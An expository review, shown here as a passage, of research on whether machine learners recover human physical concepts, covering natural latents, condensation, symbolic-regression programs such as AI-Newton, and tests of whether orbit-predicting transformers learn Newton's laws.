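Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a learner can be sure that it can express a latent variable in terms of another learner's latent variables, whatever those are. One of their motivating questions was when an old theory's concepts are guaranteed to carry over to a new theory, as Newton's gravity carries over to general relativity.

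They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable, which we can write Λ, and the two variables may be completely different. Both must satisfy a condition called *mediation*, which requires the latent variable to account for all the dependence between the two sets of observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

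In words, somebody who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Somebody draws a coin and flips it 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second thousand flips. The halves are related, since many heads in one make many heads in the other likely. Alice's latent variable is the kind of coin, and it satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the kind of coin is known.

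It also satisfies a condition called *redundancy*. Alice can read the kind of coin from either half alone, because a thousand flips will give roughly 300 heads or roughly 700 and almost never anything near 500. In the exact case,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that if Alice's is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. Their reason is that any information the two halves have in common must pass through Bob's variable, since his variable accounts for all the dependence between them. The kind of coin is information that both halves contain, so Bob's variable must determine it.

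They also prove that no weaker requirement is enough. Bob could use the first thousand flips, X₁, as his latent variable. This is clumsy but satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. He could equally well use X₂. To be sure that Bob can translate her variable in either case, Alice must choose one that is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Suppose she used the kind of coin together with the result of the seventh flip. Mediation would still hold, but nobody could recover the seventh flip from the second half, and if Bob tracked only the kind of coin, he could not translate her variable.

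### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable fails mediation by ε bits, and each half leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

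In their worked example, the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Carol flips the coin a thousand times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. A second batch of a thousand flips will nearly always give the same answer unless the bias is close to one half. On average, seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Mediation holds exactly for the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

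Alice might want to know more than which side is favoured. Suppose she divides the possible biases into ten equal brackets, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. Naming the bracket takes 3.3 bits. A thousand flips usually identify it, leaving about 0.3 bits of uncertainty on average, which comes from coins close to a boundary. Any variable that Bob uses to fully explain the dependence between the halves must therefore leave at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about Alice's bracket.

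But the bracket satisfies mediation poorly. Coins that land heads 51 and 59 per cent of the time are in the same bracket, so the first half of the flips still helps to predict the second. Narrower brackets would reduce this problem but would be harder to identify from the data, because a thousand flips determine the bias of a nearly fair coin only to within about 1.6 percentage points. When a quantity varies continuously and the data are limited, there is a tradeoff between the two conditions. Both are easiest to satisfy in cases like the bag, where there are a few well-separated possibilities and every part of the data contains plenty of evidence about which one holds.

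### What the guarantee leaves out

A translation can exist but be too hard to compute to be useful. Bob might store the kind of coin in a code so elaborate that no computer could decipher it in the lifetime of the universe. His variable would still determine Alice's in the theorem's sense, which concerns only information and not the computation needed to extract it. The theorem therefore does not refute the reply that nothing guarantees a *simple* mapping between theories. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which variables.

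The proof also shows how little Bob needs to have in common with Alice. If he only stores the first thousand flips, Alice's variable is a function of what he stores, because she could count the heads. But it would be odd to say that Bob has the concept of a kind of coin when he only has the data from which somebody else could work it out. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems that can pass on only limited information will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

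Researchers can prove stronger conclusions by assuming more about where the data come from. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified without assuming their type if the classes of data are diverse enough. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) studies language models that predict the next word. It assumes that hidden concepts generated the text, that the context nearly determines those concepts, and that the possible next words are sufficiently varied. It then shows that each of the model's internal numbers is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. This relation is much simpler than the arbitrary function Bob might need, but it depends on assuming that the concepts were in the data to begin with.

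The theorem's assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the same observations is also a strong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that one person's latent variable can be another's observation. Neptune was a latent variable for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but an observation for Johann Galle, who saw it through a telescope. Two learners with different instruments may not have enough observations in common for the theorem to apply.

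### Temperature, mass, force and time

Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as an example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, every small region has the same temperature, and the molecular speeds in a single cubic millimetre of air would determine it to within a few millionths of a degree. The chaotic motion of the molecules destroys any other relation between regions that are far enough apart. Temperature therefore very nearly satisfies both conditions.

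Nagel and Feyerabend disagreed over how the temperature defined by heat engines relates to average molecular energy. If both quantities are natural latents for the same regions of gas, each must be very nearly a function of the other. Feyerabend could still argue that the words differ in meaning, but he could not deny that a conversion exists. The guarantee does not apply to a room with a hot radiator at one end, where no single temperature describes every region.

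Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are easy to apply informally to mass, though they do not discuss mass, force or absolute time themselves. Somebody could measure a brick's mass in a collision, and again from how fast it bounces on a spring. Given the mass, the errors in the two experiments are independent. Mass therefore looks like a good candidate for something both learners must share, although the theorem does not settle whether it is rest mass or relativistic mass. At 30 m/s a body's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by five parts in a thousand trillion, so experiments on slow bricks cannot distinguish them. This fits Field's view that Newton's word "mass" was ambiguous.

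The guarantee also does not preserve the form of the laws. A physicist who recorded the reciprocal of each body's mass would have the same information as one who recorded the mass, so the theorem treats the two quantities as equivalent. But the rule that masses add would look different, since two bodies with reciprocal masses of 1 would combine into one with a reciprocal mass of ½. Translation in this sense requires more than agreement in predictions but less than agreement in laws.

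Newton–Cartan theory is an existing example of Bob for gravitational force, since it predicts the same motions as Newton's theory without a gravitational force. The total gravitational force fails the redundancy condition unless we assume something about distant matter, because we cannot detect a uniform acceleration of the whole universe from relative motions. The rate at which two falling apples approach each other meets the condition, and both theories contain it. The force in a stretched spring also does better than the total gravitational force, since we can measure it from either the spring's length or the acceleration of the weight on its end.

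Absolute time divides in a similar way. In one building, any good clock gives the time, and once we know the time, the small errors of different clocks are unrelated. A relativist's account of those clocks must therefore very nearly determine the Newtonian time of day. But no observation made in the building establishes which event in the Andromeda galaxy is happening now, so Newton's universal present fails the redundancy condition, and a relativist can predict every clock reading without it.

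These verdicts agree with those from earlier historical and philosophical arguments, which is some evidence that the conditions pick out the right feature. But we already knew which concepts relativity had kept, so the agreement is not independent evidence about an unknown theory.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a theory has many related concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with whole systems of variables. It starts from the idea that a good description should let us answer any question about the data, including questions about small parts of it, by consulting as little of the description as possible. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares such a description to a set of notebooks at an information desk, each labelled with the questions for which it is needed. A clerk must fetch every notebook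 that bears on a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the pile small.

*Elementary condensation* gives an example with three words. One coin toss decides whether the topic is animals or tools, and then a toss for each word chooses between "cat" and "dog" or between "hammer" and "saw". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. But the two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic, which has been read twice. If the topic is stored once, labeled as applying to all three words, and each word has a single bit of its own, the same question requires reading only 3 bits.

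Suppose two descriptions both answer every question using the least possible information. Eisenstat's theorem shows that, for any group of words, everything one description files under that group or a larger group containing it determines everything the other files there. *A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one variable contains everything shared.

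Agreement is looser when the descriptions are only nearly as efficient as possible. *Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems, gives the example of a walk made of random steps left or right. One summary of the walk records the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another does the same but divides the walk at different moments. The positions in the two summaries don't correspond one to one, but each position in one can be estimated fairly well from a few positions in the other. Two physical theories could be related in the same way, with each word in one having a short paraphrase in the other but no single equivalent.

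The theory is at an early stage. According to the review, some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and the theory measures how much one must read but not the computation needed to use it. *Elementary condensation* adds that Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good description. Its experiments score concepts taken from small language models and do not test whether two good descriptions agree.

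### A world seen through human instruments

Wentworth thinks natural latents are usually features of the world that do not depend on the observer. For example, a gas's energy, volume and number of particles contain all the information that helps any observer, human or not, predict its behaviour a short time later. According to the review, Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective and prefers to speak of what different minds have in common, although his own theorem also gives conditions under which one set of concepts is correct.

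Critics accept the mathematics but question whether the important features of the world generally meet its conditions. They argue that people choose how to divide the data into parts, and that even the textbook reduction of thermodynamics to molecular motion depends on a choice of how coarsely to describe the gas. They also argue that singular limits divide physics into a patchwork of theories for different scales, so more data need not lead to one set of concepts. Where machine learning systems have converged on similar internal representations, the critics' simpler explanation is that the systems learned from similar photographs and texts and tend to adopt similar kinds of rule. More kinds of data would not remove the difficulty, since satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed to record what they considered worth recording.

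The defenders have a partial answer to the point about scale. A learner that tracked every molecule could still calculate the temperature of each cubic millimetre, so a coarse concept remains available to a learner with finer observations. Sharing a concept depends instead on having the observations for which it is natural. A learner that could detect only neutrinos, which almost always pass through the Earth without interacting, would have little reason to form the concept of a solid surface, and no theorem about shared observations would imply that it must.

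If a machine's theory were at least as accurate as ours about our own measurements, the guarantee would apply to every quantity that is natural over those measurements, because the machine would share them with us, provided that it also explained how the measurements depend on one another. We could then in principle recover temperature from its theory, though we might not be able to recover gravitational force. But the measurements would already be divided into lengths, times and temperatures when the machine received them, so agreement between its concepts and ours could reflect that division as much as the structure of the world.

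## Programs that search data for equations and variables

Researchers have built many programs that look for laws in physical data, and several have recovered Newton's laws or something close to them. People choose the variables in the data, the operations a formula may contain and the measure of simplicity used to select between formulas, and critics object that these choices settle the answer beforehand. How much they determine the result varies between programs.

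### Formulas before 2025

A symbolic regression program builds formulas from a list of variables, constants and operations. It randomly alters and recombines these formulas and keeps the ones that fit the data best. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the program needs a rule for weighing accuracy against length. PySR, a widely used program, compares each formula with the next simpler one and scores it by the improvement in fit per added term or operation.

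Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning*, gave a program only the successive positions of a ball in simulated two-dimensional worlds. Different forces acted in different parts of each world. The program worked out the boundaries and trained a small neural network for each region to predict the next position from the previous two. In one region, the network's rule for horizontal position was, apart from two negligible terms,

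next = 1.9999999 × current − 0.99999994 × previous + 0.010882.

The program then tried replacing the fitted numbers with whole numbers or fractions. It kept a replacement if this reduced the number of bits needed to write down the rule and its errors. By its measure, the fraction 3/2 costs 3 bits and an unrounded 1.4999917 costs about 33. The rule became

next = 2 × current − previous + 0.010882,

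which means that the ball moves a little further in each step than in the one before, always by the same amount. This is constant acceleration. The program solved 37 of 40 worlds by a strict standard, which required every whole number and fraction to be exact, but it did not exactly solve any world containing a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another).

The program matched human physics in its predictions and, after a little algebra, in its laws. It had no concept of force or mass, and Wu and Tegmark supplied the name "gravity" for the rule above. Its preference for round numbers suits Newton's physics but is an assumption about the world. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that Mercury's orbit could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. By Wu and Tegmark's measure, the longer exponent takes about 31 more bits to describe, so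 the program would keep it only if it shortened the description of the errors by more than that. The round number was the better choice here, because relativity explains Mercury's orbit with a correction of a different form.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies, and they then used PySR to find a formula for it. The result was Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the motions better than the network did.

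Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's mechanics into their network. They made the two interactions in each pair equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. To impose the second law, they divided the total interaction on each body by one adjustable number, which therefore had to act as its mass. Training determined the values of the masses, but the design already assumed that each body has one. They did not build in how gravity weakens with distance, so the network had to learn that from the data.

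They also gave PySR the distance r between two bodies as well as its components x, y and z. With r, the x component of the force can be written as proportional to x/r³, which takes five symbols, counting every variable, number and operation. Without r, it has to be written as proportional to x/(x² + y² + z²)^1.5, which takes 15. A law can therefore look simple or complicated depending on which variables people supply.

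The data also depend on existing physics, because NASA's Horizons service computes the positions from a model of gravity that people fitted to observations and that includes relativistic corrections. Over 30 years, Mercury's perihelion in these data advances about 13 arcseconds more than Newton's theory predicts. The correction changes Mercury's acceleration by only about one part in ten million, far less than the network's errors. Lemos and colleagues' search with PySR therefore returned Newton's law, a limiting case of general relativity, even though the data included relativistic effects.

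They write that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, and their own assumptions clearly helped. Researchers could not recover gravitation from a later network trained only to predict orbits. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, which researchers found by applying the same combination of network and symbolic regression to a detailed simulation. The formula uses the masses of nearby cosmic structures, so its variables still came from humans.

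### Variables before 2025

Some programs look for the variables themselves. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, trained a network called SciNet to compress observations into a few numbers and answer questions using only those numbers. In one test, they gave it the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and asked for their directions in later weeks. It stored two numbers, each a weighted sum of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which looks like Copernicus's switch to a Sun-centred description.

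Iten and colleagues required the stored numbers to change by a fixed amount each week, and they simulated the planets on circular orbits. Seen from the Sun, Earth then moves at a steady 6.9 degrees a week and Mars at 3.7. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down and moves backwards for about ten weeks. These two choices nearly dictate that the network will store angles measured from the Sun. They also explain why it stored weighted sums of those angles, since the sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) obtained the same result with a different network, which learned its own rule for how the stored numbers change. Under that rule, both numbers changed at a steady rate. The simulated planets still moved steadily around the Sun, so the data favoured that result.

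Real planets follow ellipses. The direction of Mars from the Sun can differ by up to 11 degrees from what steady motion would give, while its direction from the empty focus of the ellipse differs by only about a tenth of a degree. If SciNet had used real positions and still had to store steadily changing numbers, it would probably have stored something closer to the angle around Ptolemy's equant than to the Sun-centred angle. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence, calling the standard for a good set of variables "a choice we have to make".

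The number of variables depends less on such choices. SciNet needed two numbers to describe a single quantum bit, the simplest quantum system, and six to describe a pair. Quantum mechanics requires the same counts, which Iten and colleagues had not given the network.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video, so they did not have to choose physical quantities to measure. Their nine systems included pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. Each video frame contained 49,152 numbers, although two variables are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. They trained a network to predict the next frames, then treated its compressed descriptions of the scene as points in space. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it if the points lie along a line, and quadruples the number if they lie on a surface.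 They used this to estimate how many variables each system has, then trained a second network to describe the system with exactly that many.

This method gives the number of variables but does not determine which ones to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a pendulum's angle and speed could be replaced by other quantities, such as its kinetic and potential energies. Some of the variables the method finds match no textbook quantity. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that these variables jump abruptly during a video while the pendulum moves smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also found them highly disorganised. In both works, requiring the variables to change smoothly produced more familiar ones.

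*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* also reports better estimates of the number of variables. For a double pendulum, which has four, the earlier method gave 3.5 and the new method gave 4.0. For an elastic double pendulum, which has six, the estimate rose from 4.5 to 6.0. The variables therefore resembled human ones largely because people had added a preference for smoothness, even though the original data were only pixels.

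### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), the most ambitious of these programs, defines its own concepts and writes them as formulas. Fang and colleagues tested it on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and added random errors to the data. The experiments ranged from a single ball in free motion to four balls joined by four springs, and included collisions, falling bodies and orbits.

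The program started with the positions of the balls, the distances between them, the lengths of the springs and the clock time. It could add, subtract, multiply, divide, take whole-number powers and calculate rates of change. Its language also allowed statements about every ball, sums over all balls, and two forms of law, in which an expression either stays constant or equals zero.

In each trial, the program picks one experiment and a few concepts to examine. It scores each experiment by

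recent success + 1/√(1 + N),

where N is the number of times it has already chosen that experiment. An untried experiment gets a bonus of 1, which falls to 0.5 after three attempts. The program starts with short trials, which favour simple experiments, and allows more time when it stops finding anything new. It then looks for relations among the chosen concepts and discards any that follow from simpler ones.

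If some quantity stays constant in an experiment, the program defines it as a new concept and tries it in other experiments. If a relation holds in several experiments, the program proposes it as a general law. When a general law fails in a new experiment, the program tries adding a simple term. It reached the conservation of energy this way. In collisions between balls, the total of mv² is the same before and after, but it does not stay constant for a ball on a spring. Suppose a 1 kg ball moves through the middle of its swing at 2 m/s, on a spring that pulls with 100 newtons per metre of stretch. In joules, mv² is 4 in the middle, 3 when the ball is 10 cm out and 0 when it stops at 20 cm. The quantity kx², where k is the spring's stiffness and x the stretch, is 0, 1 and 4 at the same points. The sum is always 4, so the law holds for the spring too once kx² is added.

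AI-Newton's versions of energy conservation and Newton's second law differ from the textbook ones by a factor of two. In the energy law, textbooks put ½ in front of both the kinetic and spring terms. Which version is right cannot be determined from the data, because twice a constant quantity is also constant.

The program defines a ball's mass by measuring how far the ball stretches a particular spring when hung from it. If a 1 kg ball stretches the spring by 10 cm, a 2 kg ball has a "mass" of 20 cm. In some runs, the program instead defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The program found that the two always agreed and kept only one.

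Over ten runs of up to 1,200 trials each, the program found on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. It usually found simple concepts such as mass before complex ones such as energy. It found spring stiffness from a ball on a horizontal spring, and the acceleration of gravity, g, from falling or thrown balls. It found kinetic energy from collisions, then added the potential energies of springs, of gravity near the ground and of gravity between distant bodies. It built up Newton's second law in a similar way, starting from acceleration. The order and timing of the discoveries, and the experiments that led to them, varied considerably between runs. Momentum, for example, came from collisions in some runs and from orbits in others. When Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random, the program still found the important laws, though the time it took changed.

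AI-Newton therefore agreed with human physics in predictions, in laws and in several central concepts. Fang and colleagues say that it had no prior physical knowledge, which is true of mass, force and energy. But people had already sorted the world into balls and springs, provided coordinates and a clock, and decided that a law should be a constant or a zero. Newton's equations had also generated the data. Fang and colleagues changed the experiments but not the starting language, so their tests show that the result does not depend much on particular experiments and leave open how much it depends on the language. They discuss only the familiar concepts among the 90, and some of the rest may be concepts that no physicist uses. (The total also includes the separate components of quantities such as velocity, because the program has no vectors.)

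### Whether separately trained systems agree

Physicists have two standard ways to write Newton's mechanics with a single function. The Hamiltonian is kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Each has its own rule for calculating accelerations, but both give the same predictions.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could use either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian rule. For each physical system, it learns a function S of position x and velocity y. It then predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms made from x, y and the rates at which S changes, with the same weights for every system. For a mass on a spring, with suitable units, the true acceleration is −x. The Hamiltonian rule gives this from S = ½y² + ½x², and the Lagrangian rule from S = ½y² − ½x².

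Fu and colleagues trained up to 1,000 copies of the network, which differed only in their random starting values, and added harder systems one at a time. The systems included a pendulum, gravity, a spring moving at relativistic speeds and two invented systems. A copy trained only on the spring used 42 terms when one would have been enough, but most of the terms rose and fell together. As systems were added, the copies used fewer terms, and some copies that had fitted the early systems failed on later ones. More than 90 per cent of the copies learned something like a Hamiltonian from the spring or pendulum, but most switched to something like a Lagrangian on the harder systems.

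Fu and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that separately trained systems agree. One caveat that undermines much of the result is that they supplied velocity, while Hamilton's rule needs momentum. The two are proportional for slow bodies, so the difference does not matter there, but for the relativistic spring at half the speed of light, applying the rule to velocity overstates the acceleration by 54 per cent. They acknowledge that the move towards the Lagrangian is not very surprising with these coordinates, and they propose letting the network choose its own.

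Their measure of agreement is also weaker than it looks. They compared the main pattern of activity in the last layer of each copy and found strong correlations. But they note in an appendix that for the simpler systems this pattern mostly follows the true acceleration, so the patterns of any two accurate networks would be correlated, whatever their internal theories.

A side experiment by Fu and colleagues bears on why old laws survive. Copies of the program that were given the spring first kept using terms containing x, which had worked for that system. Copies given harder systems first relied more on other terms. The order of learning therefore affected the final theory, as it might in a community of physicists who keep reusing the tools they have.

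### A correction to accepted assumptions

In these examples, people knew the laws or could check them against a simulation. The interactions in a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small particles, are less well understood. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues filmed 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floating in argon plasma.

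Yu and colleagues' model assumes Newton's second law for horizontal motion. The acceleration of each sphere is the sum of the pushes from the other spheres, a push from the surroundings and a drag proportional to its velocity, and three neural networks learn these three parts. Ions streaming past each sphere leave a wake that affects the sphere below it, so they did not build in Newton's third law, as Lemos and colleagues had, which would make the forces between two spheres equal and opposite. In the trained model, one sphere could push another about twice as hard as it was pushed back, a result that the third law would have ruled out.

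The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration, in data that they had not used for training. It also gave each sphere's mass in two ways, from the drag and from the interactions, and the two agreed. Yu and colleagues then fitted a standard formula to the learned forces and found two departures from common assumptions:

- Physicists often assume that the distance over which the plasma screens a charge depends only on the plasma. In the fits, it increased with the size of the spheres and varied by almost a factor of three.
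- In the simplest theory, a sphere's charge grows as the cube root of its mass. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. For a sphere with eight times the mass, the simplest theory predicts twice the charge, and a power of 0.80 predicts more than five times.

To check whether the method had created these departures, they simulated spheres that obeyed the usual assumptions. The model recovered the charges accurately, so the second departure is probably real, though they cannot explain it. Collisions between ions and gas atoms should push the power below one third. The first departure is less certain, because the standard formula leaves out the wakes and the fitted screening distance may be partly compensating for that omission.

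The objection about human choices applies only partly here. Yu and colleagues chose Newton's second law, the division into three forces and the formula that defines charge and screening distance. Those choices determined which quantities the result described, but the values the program found contradicted what physicists had assumed. The result therefore corrected a law of human physics while keeping its concepts.

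### What newer programs still take from people

Later programs have automated more of the steps between data and law. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that finds Newton's law of gravitation in stages. From solar-system data, it obtains Kepler's third law, which states that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. It also finds that a body moving in a circle has acceleration 4π²r/T². Replacing T² with a constant times r³ makes the acceleration proportional to 1/r², as in Newton's law. The paper states that the program works within Newton's concepts and that symbolic regression cannot discover the nature of interactions. It suggests that creating concepts automatically may matter more than finding further relations.

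AI-Noether works in the opposite direction. It starts from a formula and a set of accepted principles and finds the smallest set of extra principles needed to derive the formula (*Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical*, 2025). A physicist who had Kepler's third law and the formula for circular motion could in principle use it to find the missing law of gravitation. This would help show whether a law found by a machine fits into human physics. So far, the method handles only laws made of sums and products of powers, with no rates of change.

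The clearest way to test the main objection is to change the human choices and see whether the result changes. Researchers have done this for smoothness in the video experiments, and the variables changed. In the solar-system test, by contrast, the network that learned its own rule for change still stored weighted sums of Sun-centred angles. The number of variables seems more stable, since two methods gave nearly the same number for a single pendulum, but they disagreed for the more complicated pendulums. Nobody has reported a comparable test for AI-Newton, such as replacing positions with less convenient measurements or allowing different forms of law.

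According to *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), the AI-Newton team plans to apply the program to quantum theory. That would be a harder test of its starting language, because a quantum experiment does not give a definite position for each object at each moment. Someone would have to decide what to record instead. Fang and colleagues also expect that quantum principles would be hard to express as formulas alone.

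## Neural networks trained only to predict

The programs in the last section wrote down formulas that people could compare with human laws. A network trained only to forecast contains no formula, so researchers have to work out whether anything in its internal numbers corresponds to a law. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network after building two of Newton's laws of motion into it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a transformer without building in those laws. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence and predicts the next item.

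### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They used Newton's laws but left out the planets' pull on one another, which is very weak. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave a transformer the bin numbers in order. Each bin was about 2.1 million km wide, which is how far the Earth travels in about 20 hours. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 20 billion bin numbers.

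The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When the network predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes every planet stays where it was.

Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using ellipses and no theory of force. Newton's laws gave the same orbits but applied to problems other than orbits too. Vafa and colleagues therefore judged the network by what it did with new problems.

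### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine a rule completely, so every learner must favour some rules over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. Someone who has learned Newton's mechanics will try rules that depend on positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues designed a test for that preference.

In one of their simpler cases, a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first, and a network learns to predict the next step from the steps so far. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at the second position. The researchers randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to each position, then train a copy of the network a little further on a small set of sequences, each labelled with the value of the position where it ends. They repeat this for 100 sets of labels. If the network treats a sequence as a way of reaching a position,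 each copy should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and the copies should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

Vafa and colleagues scored the two properties separately, from 0 for uninformative behaviour to 1 for perfect behaviour. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although every step it predicted was legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

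For the planets, the equivalent of the walker's position is the *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine future motion in Newton's mechanics. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state and trained a copy of the network on each. They compared the results with those of an *oracle*, a simple learner that received the true state directly. The network should have treated two moments alike whenever the oracle did, but it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

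### Forces without a law

To test one Newtonian quantity directly, Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining positions.

The researchers repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the planet's positions. To allow for this, they gave the network the true force at two moments in every system. Within one system, the force then varies only with distance. If the force is 4 units at one distance, Newton's law makes it 1 unit at twice that distance, and the network only had to supply this rule.

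The researchers ran symbolic regression on the network's answers, with the two masses and the distance r as variables. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first formula does not contain the distance, whereas Newton's force is about 6,000 times weaker at Neptune's distance from the Sun than at Mercury's. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's answers, it returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find the law when the answers followed it.

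The evidence does not fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one network made all the predictions. If the network had been applying a single simple but wrong law, the search should have found that law every time. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that no short formula describes the network's forces, but weaker evidence that the network contains several laws.

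### Boards with the same legal moves

If the network had not learned Newton's state, it may have learned something less detailed. Vafa and colleagues looked for this in Othello, a game where two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and nearly all the predicted moves were legal. When they trained a network further to report the whole board, it often reported the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. Similarly, the transformer's inductive bias score was 0.63 for telling apart boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves.

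A network that has to predict only the next move in Othello can ignore any detail of the board that does not affect that move. In this respect, it resembles an effective theory. But two boards that differ by one tile may allow the same moves now and different moves three turns later, so an ignored detail can soon matter.

Another of their results suggests that the transformer retained more of the board than these scores imply. After further training, it identified which colour had more tiles with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that had not been trained on games. Yet the untrained transformer matched or beat it on the two inductive bias scores. Still, across all five types of network, those with better scores tended to do better on such tasks.

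### Three explanations of a failure

When a network predicts well but fails a test of human concepts, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *The concept is absent.* The network has found some other way to predict, and nobody can calculate the human quantity from its internal numbers in any simple way.
- *The concept is present but the network does not use it.* Researchers can read the quantity from the internal numbers, but the network does not draw on it for the task in question, or does so unreliably.
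- *The training data cover too narrow a range.* The network uses the concept correctly in familiar conditions and fails outside them, and more varied data would cure the failure.

Tests of behaviour alone, such as the inductive bias probe, cannot always distinguish these. Vafa and colleagues chose such tests because many quantities may be readable from a network's internal numbers, and reading one does not show that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal numbers and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies such a test to networks that generate video. The researchers found a direction in a network's internal numbers that distinguished balls rolling right from balls rolling left. When they pushed the numbers towards "right", some balls that would have rolled left rolled right. Pushing towards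 "left" never made a ball roll right.

### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network to its bins. At the start of training, each bin has its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. After training, the best simple readout of a planet's coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could not calculate distances or a force that depends on them, which is probably why it had no concept of force.

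Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves instead of bin numbers. Each prediction became the input for the next, and small errors now grew until planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct for such mistakes, and they then predicted better than networks that used bins.

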